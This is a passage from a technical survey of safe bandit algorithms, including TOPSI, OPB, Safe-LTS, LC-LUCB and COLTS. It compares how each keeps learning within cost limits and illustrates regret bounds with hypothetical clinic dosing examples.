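The right constraint depends on whether a low cost in one case can make up for a high cost in another. For patients it cannot, because a patient harmed by a treatment is not helped when the next patient has no side effects. The limit should therefore apply to each action in each round, and to the actual cost rather than the expected cost if the severity of harm varies a lot.

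By contrast, a company that spends less on advertising on Monday can spend more on Tuesday, so a limit on total spending is enough, and a daily limit could make it miss good opportunities. The total limit should still be hard and apply to actual spending, because the company cannot spend money it doesn't have.

A safety constraint on a fleet of cars can apply to the fleet's average or to each car. The European Union limits the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, so a manufacturer may sell some heavy emitters if it sells enough clean cars. According to the European Commission, a 2025 amendment also lets manufacturers meet their targets for 2025–2027 as a three-year average instead of year by year. They pay a premium only if that average exceeds the target, according to a European Parliament summary. Good years can therefore offset bad ones, which does little damage because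 the climate responds mainly to total emissions. A constraint on brake failures has to apply to each car, because sound brakes on one car don't protect the driver of another.

### Why an approved list meets the per-action rule

If every action on an approved list has a mean cost of at most τ, the learner satisfies the per-action rule from the first round, without any cost data. It also satisfies the other limits on mean cost, because any mixture of approved actions has an average cost of at most τ, the total mean cost is at most τT, and V(T) is zero whatever Thompson sampling draws. To satisfy a limit on the actual cost, the committee must also check that each approved action's cost stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

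The list may leave out safe actions, and under hard per-action enforcement the learner can't always add them. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the problem is unsolvable for ordinary bandits with unrelated actions. The only way to learn the cost of an untried action is to play it, and that play might break the limit. A mixture rule allows some exploration. If a known safe action has cost 0 and τ is 0.1, the learner can play an untried action with probability 0.1 from the start, because the average cost stays within the limit even if the new action's cost is 1.

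## Learning which of a finite list of actions are safe

Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if actions are unrelated, no learner can test a new one without risking breaking the limit. A small example shows how much reward a learner can lose as a result.

Suppose the clinic has a standard treatment with a recovery rate of 0.50 and a 5% rate of serious side effects, and the limit τ is 10%. It also has an untried strong treatment with a recovery rate of 0.70 and a side-effect rate of either 5% or 20%. The clinic must keep to the limit in every round with probability at least 95%, whichever rate is true. If the true rate is 20%, the probability that the clinic ever gives the strong treatment can therefore be at most 5%. Until the first patient takes it, the clinic's data have the same distribution under either rate, so the probability of ever giving it is also the same. Even if the strong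 treatment is safe, then, the clinic never tries it in at least 95% of runs, and its expected regret against the best safe treatment over T = 10,000 rounds is at least 0.95 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 1,900 recoveries. This loss grows in proportion to T.

The argument assumes that the treatments are unrelated, that the clinic has no outside evidence, that the limit applies to each treatment it gives, and that it must almost never break the limit. The argument no longer holds if any of these assumptions is dropped. With a linear cost model, the clinic can learn about larger doses from small ones. A committee can use outside evidence to draw up an approved list. Without a linear model or outside evidence, the clinic can still accept a few unsafe plays or apply the limit to a random mixture of treatments.

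### Accepting a few unsafe plays

Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on safe bandits, keep every action until the data show that it is unsafe, so the learner is optimistic about costs as well as rewards. A cautious learner that played only actions whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit would never try a new action, because an untried action's cost could be as high as 1. The paper's algorithm, TOPSI (Thompson sampling with optimistic safety indices), plays every action once and then repeats the following steps.

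1. For each action, compute the lowest mean cost that is still plausible given the data.
2. Keep the actions for which this value is at most τ.
3. For each action kept, draw a reward rate from Beta(s+1, f+1), as in ordinary Thompson sampling with flat priors.
4. Play the action with the highest draw, and record its reward and its cost.

Step 1 uses the same divergence d as the Lai–Robbins bound. If N patients have taken a treatment and a fraction ĉ of them had serious side effects, the lowest plausible cost in round t is the smallest rate q for which

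N · d(ĉ‖q) ≤ ln(t (ln t)³).

In round 1,000 the right-hand side is 12.7. If 20 out of 100 patients on the strong treatment had serious side effects, the smallest such q is 0.054, so the treatment stays in the set although its observed rate is twice the limit. If 60 out of 300 did, the smallest q is 0.102, which is above the limit of 0.1, and the clinic stops giving the treatment. However, the right-hand side keeps growing with t, so the smallest q slowly falls for a treatment that nobody takes. The strong treatment would return to the set around round 1,540, and the clinic might then give it to another patient.

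TSBU, the fully Bayesian version, instead uses a quantile of a posterior as the lowest plausible cost, as the BayesUCB method does for its confidence bounds. If S of N patients had side effects, TSBU takes the δ-quantile of Beta(S, N−S+1), the value that a draw from this distribution falls below with probability δ. If S is 0, the lowest plausible cost is 0. The version with a proven regret bound uses δ = 1/(√(8N) · t (ln t)³). For 20 side effects among 100 patients in round 1,000, δ is about 1 in 9 million and the quantile is 0.050, slightly more lenient than TOPSI's 0.054. In simulations, Chen and colleagues used δ = 1/(t+1), for which they have no regret bound. In the same example, this δ gives a quantile of 0.0945, nearly high enough to exclude the treatment.

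### Why a random cost score fails

If the learner handles costs in the same way as rewards, drawing a plausible cost for each action from its posterior and keeping the actions whose draw is at most τ, it can keep dropping a safe action. This happens because the learner has to compare cost draws with a fixed number, whereas Thompson sampling compares reward draws with one another. Suppose the standard treatment is the clinic's best safe treatment and its true side-effect rate is exactly 10%, the same as the limit. More data makes the posterior narrower, but about half of it typically stays above 10%, so the clinic wrongly drops the treatment in roughly half of all rounds, however long the trial runs.

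If the next-best safe treatment has a recovery rate of 0.30, this loses about 0.10 recoveries per patient, so regret grows linearly. An unlucky start increases the loss, because a treatment with unusually many early side effects gets fewer patients and the clinic takes longer to correct its estimate. But with TOPSI or TSBU, the clinic wrongly drops its best safe treatment in at most about 17 of 10,000 rounds on average, even if that treatment's side-effect rate equals the limit.

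Chen and colleagues also simulated the random score, using three actions whose mean rewards were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and whose mean costs were the same. When the limit τ was 0.5, the best safe action was exactly at the limit, and regret grew linearly over 10,000 rounds. As they raised the limit, regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/(τ − c)², where c is the mean cost of the best safe action.

They also tried loosening the test by C · √(ln t) posterior standard deviations. Regret was linear with C = 0, and in a preliminary simulation it was also linear for C of 1/2 or more, so the method seems to need careful tuning. A working random score would be useful for large or continuous sets of actions, where sampling takes little computation and confidence bounds can take a lot.

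### How many unsafe plays to expect

The benchmark is the best safe action, whose mean reward is μ_S. For an action a that earns less than this, let d_r = d(μ(a)‖μ_S), and otherwise let d_r = 0. If its mean cost is above the limit, let d_c = d(c(a)‖τ), and otherwise let d_c = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that TOPSI plays each bad action at most

(1+ε) ln T / max(d_r, d_c)

times on average, plus terms that grow only like ln ln T. This holds for yes/no rewards and costs and every small ε > 0. Adding these numbers over the unsafe actions bounds the total number of unsafe plays, which is therefore logarithmic in T. For TSBU, the bound has ⅔ · d_c in place of d_c, because the proof requires a very small quantile.

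The larger divergence matters because the learner plays an action only if its cost still looks acceptable and its reward draw beats the others. Once the data rule out an action on either ground, the learner rarely plays it. The reward part of the proof uses Agrawal and Goyal's argument for ordinary Thompson sampling, which still works as long as the best safe action is almost always in the set.

Suppose the clinic also has a weak treatment with a recovery rate of 0.30 and a side-effect rate of 20%. The leading terms below are for 10,000 patients, with the standard treatment as the benchmark.

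| Treatment | Recovery | Side effects | d_r | d_c | TOPSI | TSBU | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.044 | 207 | 311 | 207 |
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.044 | 112 | 112 | 73 |

The last column is the number of patients that any reasonable algorithm needs. Chen and colleagues show that if rewards and costs are independent, this number is about ln T / (d_r + d_c) for large T. The reasoning is the same as for the Lai–Robbins bound. The clinic has to rule out the possibility that the weak treatment is both safe and better than the standard one, and recoveries and side effects both provide evidence against this. After 73 patients, the recoveries contribute 73 × 0.082 = 6.0 and the side effects 73 × 0.044 = 3.2, which add up to the required ln 10,000 = 9.2. TOPSI checks the two kinds of evidence separately instead of adding them, so it needs 112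 patients.

For TOPSI, this inefficiency is at most a factor of two, because the sum of two numbers is never more than twice the larger one. It affects only actions that are both unsafe and worse than the best safe action. TOPSI can rule out the strong treatment only by its side effects, so it matches the lower bound for that treatment. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025) finds the same division when the goal is to identify the best safe action instead of collecting reward while learning. A learner can eliminate an action that is both unsafe and worse by testing either its performance or its safety, but it can eliminate one that performs better than the best safe action only by testing its safety.

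Chen and colleagues measure regret by counting the larger of the lost reward and the excess cost in each round. By this measure, the leading term for TOPSI is 207 × 0.10 + 112 × 0.20, or about 43. The worst-case regret is of order √(KT ln T), the same as for Thompson sampling without a safety constraint. But about 41 of the 207 patients on the strong treatment have serious side effects, compared with about 10 if they had received the standard one. TOPSI also gives every treatment to at least one patient, so a committee still has to remove any treatment that could kill with a single dose beforehand.

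### Simulations of the single-action methods

In the four-action comparison with mixture methods, the mean costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the mean rewards were 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and the cost limit was 0.5. The single-action method made about 550 unsafe plays, but this version used confidence bounds for both rewards and costs, so the count is not a result for TOPSI or TSBU. It still agrees well with the theory, since the unsafe action has d_r = 0 and d_c = d(0.6‖0.5) = 0.0201, and ln 50,000 / 0.0201 is about 537.

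In another simulation, the third action's mean reward was 0.5 instead of 0.6, which made playing it alone exactly as good as splitting the rounds evenly between the second and fourth actions. The mixture methods settled on one or the other roughly at random, so their average number of unsafe plays grew linearly.

Chen and colleagues then tested their methods on simulated patients based on the arthritis trial, with 500 runs of 50,000 rounds each. The response rates for doses of 0, 25, 75, 150 and 300 mg were 36.0%, 34.0%, 46.9%, 46.5% and 53.7%, and the infection rates were 16.0%, 25.9%, 18.4%, 20.9% and 29.3%. With a 21% limit on the infection rate, the best safe dose is 75 mg, and the 25 mg and 300 mg doses are unsafe.

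For the unsafe doses, the leading term of the bound is about 81 ln T, or 880 patients. About 570 of them get the 300 mg dose, which works best and can be ruled out only by its infections. The leading term for regret is 137 ln T, or about 1,480, but this is too high. Almost all of it comes from the 150 mg dose, which is only 0.004 worse than the best safe dose and so can add at most 200 over the whole run.

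Both regret and unsafe plays stayed well within the bounds. Thompson sampling for rewards worked better than confidence bounds, and also using a posterior quantile for costs worked best. Chen and colleagues caution that the simulated outcomes were yes/no draws, which suit the Beta priors and may favor the Bayesian methods. They also drew responses and infections independently, though the two may be linked in real patients.

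In a simpler problem with three actions, δ = 1/(t+1) gave lower average regret than the quantile used in the proof, but its regret was very high in rare runs. A clinic that gets only one run might prefer the proof's more lenient quantile, even though it leads to more unsafe plays.

Where the limit is set also matters a great deal. With a limit of 19%, the 150 mg dose becomes unsafe by 1.9 percentage points, and the leading term for that dose alone is about 9,400 of the 50,000 patients.

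### Limiting the average cost of a mixture

A mixture rule allows an algorithm to try new actions with a small probability. Pacchiano and colleagues use this rule in OPB (optimism-pessimism bandit), an algorithm for finite lists of actions. OPB requires one action that is already known to be safe.

1. For each action, compute an upper bound on the mean reward and an upper bound on the mean cost.
2. Find the probabilities that give the highest average reward bound while keeping the average cost bound at or below τ.
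3. Draw an action with these probabilities and record its reward and cost.

The second step is a linear program. With one limit, it always has a solution that mixes at most two actions, so it is easy to compute. With high probability, every mixture the learner uses meets the limit.

The learner can explore faster when the known action has a larger safety margin. The standard treatment has a margin of 0.05. If the strong treatment's side-effect rate could be as high as 1, the clinic may give it with probability p only if 0.05 · (1−p) + p ≤ 0.10, so p is at most 5.3%. If the standard treatment had a side-effect rate of 9%, the margin would be 0.01 and p at most 1.1%. At these starting probabilities, giving the strong treatment to 100 patients takes about 1,900 rounds with the margin of 0.05 and 9,100 with the margin of 0.01. The clinic can increase p as its estimate of the strong treatment's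 side-effect rate becomes more precise.

Write r₀ and c₀ for the mean reward and cost of the known safe action. Regret against the best mixture within the limit is then at most of order

(1 + 2(1−r₀)/(τ−c₀)) · √(KT),

up to logarithms. For the clinic, the factor in front is 21 with the margin of 0.05 and, with the same recovery rate, 101 with the margin of 0.01. It arises because pessimistic cost estimates may rule out the best mixture for a while. To make up for this, the algorithm enlarges the bonus for uncertain rewards by the same factor, so that some permitted mixture still looks at least as good as the best one.

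*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier bound of order √(KT)/(τ−c₀). It lacks the term 1−r₀, so it does not improve when the known safe action already works well. Even the newer bound is far too loose for a clinic of this size. With three treatments, 10,000 patients and a 5% chance of failure, the newer bound is about 101,000 lost recoveries.

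Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that, for long enough runs, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √((K−1)T)/27 and (1−r₀)/(21(τ−c₀)²). With three treatments and a million patients, this lower bound is 52 for a margin of 0.05 and 238 for a margin of 0.01. Its margin term does not grow with T, whereas the upper bound multiplies √T by a factor that depends on the margin.

Genalti and colleagues show that the multiplication is unavoidable if an adversary can choose the rewards, because regret must then be at least of order D√T divided by the margin. Here D measures the typical difference in reward between the known safe strategy and the best one within the limit. Their algorithm's regret bound has two parts, which they call the safety complexity and the bandit complexity. The safety complexity nearly disappears if the known safe strategy earns almost as much as the best one.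 The bandit complexity depends on the total loss of the best strategy, as it would without constraints. The upper bound on this part still contains the margin, though they conjecture that a better analysis would remove it.

As in the two-action example, the best mixture keeps harming patients after the learning is over. In the clinic, it gives the strong treatment to one patient in three, which brings the average rate of serious side effects to the 10% limit (⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 20%). Over 10,000 patients, about 3,330 get a treatment that exceeds the limit, compared with the 207 in TOPSI's leading term. Compared with giving everyone the standard treatment, the mixture adds about 670 recoveries and 500 serious side effects. A better learning algorithm would not change these numbers, because they come from the benchmark itself.

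### Newer results for mixtures

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, assume that a safe strategy exists, but not that the learner knows one in advance. Their algorithm first plays all the actions equally often for about √T rounds, then chooses among the mixtures of actions that still look safe under optimistic cost estimates. If costs come from a fixed distribution, its regret and positive-part violation are of order √T up to logarithms, even when the rewards change arbitrarily. The violation is computed from the mixture's average cost.

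The guarantees weaken gradually if the mean costs drift, and the regret guarantee can weaken much more than the safety guarantee. Let C be the total amount by which the mean costs depart from fixed values over all T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the violation bound becomes √T + C and the regret bound becomes √T + C√T. If a contaminated batch raises one treatment's side-effect rate by 0.2 for 50 patients, C is at most 10. Over 10,000 patients, that adds at most 10 to the violation bound but up to 1,000 to the regret bound.

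TOPSI's bounds are logarithmic, while these are of order √T, partly because the learner has to tune the probabilities in a mixture. The best mixture often has an expected cost exactly at the limit, so the learner needs precise cost estimates to set the probabilities. After t rounds, these estimates are typically still off by about 1/√t. Giving the strong treatment too high a probability breaks the limit and too low a probability loses reward, and over T rounds these errors add up to about √T. A learner looking for a single best action has no probabilities to tune once it has found that action.

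Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, show that the learner can choose whether most of this error appears as regret or as constraint violations. They study problems with a finite number of contexts, in which each action must earn a minimum average revenue across all contexts. A film platform, for example, might guarantee every provider a certain level of viewing while recommending films that suit each user. Their optimistic algorithm's regret grows only as a power of ln T, but its violations are of order √T. A pessimistic version reverses the two rates, but requires that some policy exceed every minimum by a positive margin. They also prove a lower bound showing that this dependence on T cannot be improved in general.

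For the film platform, the choice depends on whether missing a provider's guarantee is worse than showing users less suitable films. In a clinic where the constraint protects patients, the pessimistic approach is the natural one, though it moves toward the best mixture more slowly.

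## Learning a safe region when costs are linear

When costs are linear, the costs measured at small doses help predict those at larger ones, so the clinic can try new doses without breaking the limit. It can start low, measure the cost, and raise the dose as far as the measurements allow. Regret is again measured against the best safe action.

### Extrapolating from small doses

Suppose the clinic chooses a dose x between 0 and 1 for each patient. The mean cost is 0.5x and the limit τ is 0.3, so the highest safe dose is 0.6. The clinic doesn't know the slope, but it knows that the mean cost is proportional to the dose and that the slope is at most 1. If the slope were 1, a dose of 0.3 would have a mean cost of 0.3, so the clinic can safely start with any dose up to 0.3. Once it has estimated the slope as 0.5, to within 0.05, it knows the slope is at most 0.55. It can then raise the dose to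 0.3/0.55 ≈ 0.545, even though no patient has yet had more than 0.3.

Estimating the slope takes more patients at smaller doses. If a single cost measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, the clinic needs about 180 patients at a dose of 0.3 to bring two standard errors of the slope down to 0.05. It would need about 45 at a dose of 0.6, because the cost is twice as large and the noise is the same.

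The highest dose the clinic can certify approaches 0.6. After n patients at doses near 0.6, two standard errors of the slope are about 0.33/√n, which keeps the dose about 0.4/√n below 0.6. If the mean reward equals the dose, these shortfalls add up to a regret of about 0.8√T over T patients, or 80 over 10,000. Regret can grow as slowly as ln T when the clinic only has to decide which actions on a finite list are safe. Here it has to locate a boundary, and the remaining imprecision adds to the regret in every round.

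Extrapolating from low doses can allow unsafe ones if the mean cost is not linear. Suppose the true cost of dose x is x², so that the highest safe dose is about 0.55. At a dose of 0.3 the mean cost is 0.09, which fits a line with slope 0.3. A clinic that has measured this slope to within 0.05 would allow doses up to 0.3/0.35 = 0.86, where the mean cost is 0.73, more than twice the limit. The guarantees below all assume that the mean cost is linear.

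The approach also works for several unrelated treatments if the clinic can adjust each dose. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the set of actions is star-convex around a known safe action, so the learner can play any point on the line between that action and any other available one. With three drugs and "no treatment" as the safe action, the set consists of three rays, one per drug. The clinic learns nothing about drug B from patients on drug A, but it can start B at a dose too small to break the limit. Hard enforcement fails when the clinic can give only full doses, because it then has no small dose to start with.

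Each action has a feature vector b and an uncertainty s(b) = √(bᵀB⁻¹b), as in linear Thompson sampling. Its mean reward is b·θ and its mean cost is b·γ, where θ and γ are unknown. With high probability, every action's true mean cost is within β·s(b) of its estimate, where β is of order √d. A cautious learner therefore treats an action as safe only if its estimated cost plus β·s(b) is at most the cost limit τ.

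### Safe-LTS

Safe-LTS, by Moradipari and colleagues, was the first Thompson sampling algorithm with a regret guarantee for this problem. It assumes a convex set of actions that includes doing nothing, which has no cost. Each round has four steps.

1. Estimate θ and γ by least squares from all past rounds.
2. Draw a random reward vector θ̃, as in linear Thompson sampling.
3. Keep only the actions whose cost is at most τ under every plausible cost vector γ.
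4. Play the kept action with the highest b·θ̃, and record its reward and cost.

The algorithm draws only the reward vector at random. Safety depends on the confidence region for γ, so an unlucky draw can lower the reward but cannot make the learner break the limit.

At first, the cautious list may leave out the best action, as it did the dose of 0.6. This breaks the usual proof for Thompson sampling, which needs the learner to be optimistic every so often, meaning that the drawn reward of the action it plays is at least the true reward of the best action. Without constraints, a high draw for the best action is enough, since the learner can always play it. In the dose example, the best safe reward is 0.6, but the clinic can initially give a dose of at most 0.3. The drawn reward slope would have to be at least 2, twice the true slope, for a dose of 0.3 to appear to match that reward.

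Moradipari and colleagues solve this by making the perturbations larger. Let b* be the best safe action. Its cautious cost is at most τ + 2β·s(b*), because the estimate can be too high by β·s(b*) and the learner then adds the same amount again. A scaled-down version αb*, with

α = 1 / (1 + 2β·s(b*)/τ),

is therefore always on the list, and the drawn reward of the action played is at least that of αb*. So it is enough if the drawn reward of b* exceeds its true reward by the factor 1/α. The extra amount needed is 2β·s(b*)/τ times the true reward. The spread of the draws at b* is also proportional to β·s(b*), so the uncertainty cancels, and widening the draws by a fixed factor works in the first round and in the last. The factor is

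1 + 2LS/τ,

where L is the greatest length of an action vector and S the greatest possible length of θ and γ. In the dose example L and S are both 1, so the draws have to be about 7.7 times as wide as without a constraint. With a limit of 0.1 they would have to be 21 times as wide.

The regret bound for Safe-LTS is this factor times the bound for linear Thompson sampling without constraints, which is of order d^1.5 √T up to logarithmic factors. Tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore nearly triples the bound. The bound is too loose to predict regret at the scale of a clinic. For the dose example with 10,000 patients, it is several hundred thousand, but no learner that stays within the limit can have regret above 6,000.

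In simulations of 20 random problems with four features and 10,000 rounds, regret grew at about the same rate as for a Thompson sampler that knew the true safe set from the start. Moradipari and colleagues also tried shrinking the widening factor steadily to zero, since the cautious list becomes more accurate as data accumulate. This lowered regret further, though they have no proof for it.

### When one vector sets both reward and cost

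*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) had earlier given a worse regret rate for a slightly different problem, in which a single unknown vector θ determines both the reward and the cost. The cost of action b is θ·(Mb), where M is a matrix the learner knows. The learner never measures the cost and has to infer it from the rewards. One intended application is a power company that manages customers' demand while keeping the grid within its operating limits.

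Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts with T′ rounds of random actions from a small set that is safe under every possible θ. After that it picks the most optimistic action among those that are safe under every plausible θ. If the cost of the best action lies below the limit by a known positive amount, a T′ of order ln T is long enough to bring that action onto the list, and regret is of order √T. If the best action sits exactly on the limit, the list always falls short of it by an amount of order 1/√T′. The regret is then roughly

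T′ + T/√T′,

which is smallest when T′ is about T^(2/3), and the total is of the same order. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

The proof for Safe-LTS avoids the exploration phase because the uncertainty about an action's cost and the uncertainty about its reward are the same quantity, s(b). When cost and reward share a vector, the uncertainty about the cost of b is s(Mb), and playing b need not reduce it. For example, if there are two drugs and M swaps them, the cost of drug X depends on how well drug Y works. A clinic that finds X best and keeps giving it learns about X's benefit but nothing about X's cost. Random exploration prevents this but adds regret. If M leaves every action unchanged, the two uncertainties are equal again, and Moradipari and colleagues' proof gives a regret rate of √T. Amani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can beat T^(2/3)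 in general.

A shared vector does no harm if the constraint is on the reward itself. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require every round's mean reward to stay above a threshold set somewhat below the reward of a known baseline treatment. Their algorithm plays the baseline with small random deviations, but plays the action that looks best whenever it can certify that this action's reward meets the threshold. Its regret is of order √T ln T. The best action is at least as good as the baseline, so it clears the threshold by at least the gap between the two, and the difficult case of a best action on the boundary never arises. They also assume that the actions form an ellipsoid, where a small error in direction loses very little reward, as in the disk example for linear Thompson sampling.

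### The price of a small safety margin

Safe-LTS takes doing nothing as its safe action. Many real problems have a better starting point, such as a standard treatment with known reward r₀ and known cost c₀ below τ. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm LC-LUCB starts from such an action, b₀. It keeps the actions that are safe under every plausible cost vector and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. This set may exclude the best action b*, so LC-LUCB compensates with a larger bonus for uncertain rewards, as OPB does for finite lists of actions. The size of the increase is derived by considering mixtures of b* and b₀.

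Let r* be the reward of b*, and let u be the uncertainty about its cost. Because the learner already knows the cost along b₀, u concerns only the part of b* that points in other directions. Now take the action a fraction p of the way from b₀ to b*. Its cautious cost is at most (1−p)c₀ + p(τ + 2u), which equals τ when

p = (τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + 2u).

So this mixture is in the set of actions the algorithm considers safe. With an uncertainty of 0.05, it goes two thirds of the way from the known safe action to the best action if the safety margin τ − c₀ is 0.2, and one third of the way if the margin is 0.05.

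Relative to b*, the mixture loses (1−p)(r* − r₀) in reward. If the learner multiplies its usual reward bonus by α, the mixture's optimistic reward exceeds its true reward by at least (α−1)pu. The mixture therefore looks at least as good as b* really is when (α−1)pu ≥ (1−p)(r* − r₀). Inserting the value of p makes u cancel, which leaves

α ≥ 1 + 2(r* − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

Rewards are at most 1, so LC-LUCB sets α = 1 + 2(1−r₀)/(τ−c₀). With this choice the learner is optimistic in every round, and its regret is at most α times the usual bound for an optimistic linear algorithm. Up to constants and logarithms, that is

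(1 + (1−r₀)/(τ−c₀)) · d√T.

OPB's bound contains the same factor α. With a margin of 0.05, α falls from 21 to 3 if the reward of the safe action rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so a learner whose safe action is nearly ideal loses little by being cautious. If the learner must satisfy several limits at once, the smallest margin replaces τ − c₀. If the learner does not know r₀ and c₀, it can estimate them by playing the safe action for a while, which adds regret of order ln T times the larger of (1−r₀)/(τ−c₀)² and 1/(1−r₀).

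The lower bound for finite lists has a linear counterpart. For long enough runs, no algorithm that meets the constraint can guarantee regret below the larger of d√T/(8e²) and the same margin term as before, (1−r₀)/(21(τ−c₀)²). The margin τ−c₀ is squared because the learner can deviate only slightly at the start. If an untried direction could have a very high cost, the learner can move only a distance proportional to the margin in that direction, so the change in cost it must detect is also proportional to the margin. Detecting a change of size ε through constant noise takes about 1/ε² rounds, and the learner can lose up to 1 − r₀ in each of them.

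With 10 features, a million rounds and r₀ = 0.5, the d√T term is about 169, and the margin term exceeds it only if the margin is below about 0.012. The gap between the lower and upper bounds can be large. If the margin shrinks like 1/T^(3/8) and the number of features is fixed, the lower bound grows like T^(3/4) and the upper bound like T^(7/8), compared with √T for learning without constraints. If the margin is as small as 1/√T, regret must grow in proportion to T.

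Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the quadratic dependence in the lower bound is the best possible. In the dose example, a learner that certifies every dose does have its regret multiplied by 1/τ, because its shortfall as a fraction of the best dose is the uncertainty about that dose's cost divided by τ. Halving both the slope and the limit leaves the best dose at 0.6 but doubles the regret from about 0.8√T to 1.6√T.

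The bound for LC-LUCB is smaller than the one for Safe-LTS by a factor of √d, the usual difference between optimistic algorithms and Thompson sampling with a widened posterior. It also allows the available actions to change from round to round, which the theorem for Safe-LTS does not. In simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS in every setting they tried. These were ten rays in ten dimensions with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and random problems on a ball in five and ten dimensions. But they averaged over only ten runs, and the theorem for Safe-LTS does not cover the first experiment because ten rays do not form a convex set.

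Moradipari and colleagues had tested a very similar optimistic algorithm that multiplies its bonus by 1 + 2LS/τ. It beat Safe-LTS on many problems, but on at least one problem its regret grew clearly faster than √T. An optimistic algorithm with ordinary bonuses always did worse than Safe-LTS because it didn't enlarge its safe set enough.

Thompson sampling has a computational advantage over LC-LUCB on general convex sets. LC-LUCB is fast on a finite number of rays, because it only has to find the highest certified dose on each ray and compare the results. But finding the most optimistic action on a general convex set can be intractable, and Pacchiano and colleagues had to replace their ball with a collection of random rays. Safe-LTS maximizes a linear function over the same cautious set, which is a standard convex problem.

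### Choosing a direction and then a dose

Given the mixing argument, the learner can also search over directions. On each ray, the best action is the largest safe dose as long as the treatment helps at all, so the main choice is the direction. In *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023), the learner picks a direction using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, then scales the action down until it is certainly safe. This method needs no widened bonus. Its regret bound is still of order d√T divided by the limit on the cost, but in the paper's simulations it did better than widened bonuses when the constraint was loose.

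The separation helps when one direction is clearly best. If the best safe action beats every safe action in other directions by at least Δ, the learner picks a wrong direction only about d² ln²T/Δ² times, ignoring the dependence on the limit. After that, it has a one-dimensional problem like the dose example. A version that is given Δ has regret of order d²/Δ + √T, so the number of features no longer multiplies √T. For a finite number of rays, another algorithm from the same paper has regret of order √(dT).

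### Accepting small violations

The methods so far need a known safe action and, with high probability, never exceed the limit. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) drops both the need for a safe action and the guarantee. Its algorithm, which later papers call DOSS, keeps every action that could still be safe given the data and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. It extends the idea behind TOPSI, the optimistic method for finite lists of actions, to a continuous set.

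In the dose example, a learner like this goes about 0.4/√n above the best dose, rather than staying that far below it, and exceeds the cost limit by about 0.2/√n. It loses no reward, but its positive-part violation adds up to 0.4√T, or 40 over 10,000 patients. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama prove that every algorithm has some problem on which either the regret or the total violation is at least of order √T, even if all the inferior corner solutions are clearly bad. The learner cannot locate the edge of the safe region more precisely than about 1/√T, so it either stays inside the edge and loses reward or crosses it and violates the limit.

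If the clinic tolerates exceeding the limit by 0.01, only about the first 400 patients in the example receive a dose that exceeds it by more than that, and the excess beyond the tolerance totals about 4 however long the trial runs. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama show that, under mild conditions, the regret of DOSS and its violations beyond any fixed tolerance are both of order ln²T. They argue that such a tolerance is often realistic, because a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has practically the same effect on a patient. Whether this holds for a particular limit is a medical judgement, and it would be a poor assumption for a dose just below one that stops the heart.

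DOSS is also impractical to run. The set of actions that could be safe is a union of many pieces, and searching it exactly is NP-hard. A standard relaxation solves (2d)^(q+1) separate optimization problems in each round, where d is the number of features and q is the number of constraints. With nine of each, that is about 3.6 trillion.

### Drawing the costs at random too

At NeurIPS 2025, Gangrade and Saligrama presented COLTS (constrained linear Thompson sampling), a family of algorithms that randomly draw both the reward vector and the cost vectors. The learner then finds the action that would be best if the drawn vectors were the true ones. If linear inequalities define the set of actions, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

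Random cost draws fail on a finite list of actions, where dropping a safe action by mistake can force a much worse choice. In a convex set, a small error in the draw changes the chosen action only slightly. If the clinic draws a cost slope of 0.52 instead of 0.5, it gives a dose of 0.577 instead of 0.6, and the error shrinks as the draws become more accurate.

Drawing the noise independently for each vector creates another problem. The proof needs draws in which b* looks safe under every constraint and at least as good as it really is. With suitable noise, each vector on its own meets this requirement with probability of about 0.28. In the least favorable case, with b* on the limit of nine constraints, all ten vectors would have to come out well at once, which has a probability of about 1 in 340,000. Gangrade and Saligrama therefore use a single random vector ζ for everything:

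- drawn reward vector = estimate + β·B^(−1/2)ζ
- every drawn cost vector = estimate − β·B^(−1/2)ζ

Noise that raises an action's reward lowers all its costs by the same amount. One favorable ζ is therefore enough, and the probability of drawing one stays at about 0.28 regardless of the number of constraints.

The algorithms differ in what they assume about safe actions. S-COLTS enforces the limit strictly and needs a known safe action b₀.

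1. Play b₀ until its safety margin is known to within a factor of two, and again later whenever its cost is too uncertain.
2. Draw ζ and find the best action for the drawn problem.
3. Move this action back towards b₀ until its cautious cost is at most τ.
4. Play the result, and record its reward and costs.

Suppose the clinic estimates the slope as 0.5 to within 0.05 and draws a slope of 0.47. The best dose for the draw is 0.638, and the clinic scales it back to 0.545. The random draw sets only the direction, while the confidence region limits how far the clinic goes in that direction. The noise can therefore be small without compromising safety, and it does not have to grow as the limit tightens. Caution still increases the regret, which is of order F·d^1.5 √T, where F = 1 + (r*−r₀)/(τ−c₀), plus a term proportional to d²(r*−r₀)/(τ−c₀)².

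E-COLTS and R-COLTS enforce the limit softly and need no known safe action. E-COLTS plays the best action for the draw without scaling it back. For a fixed number of features, it also spends on the order of √T rounds exploring a fixed set of spread-out actions. It requires only that some action be strictly below all the limits, and its regret bound uses whichever such action has the best balance of reward and margin. The bound also has a term that grows with the fourth power of 1/margin.

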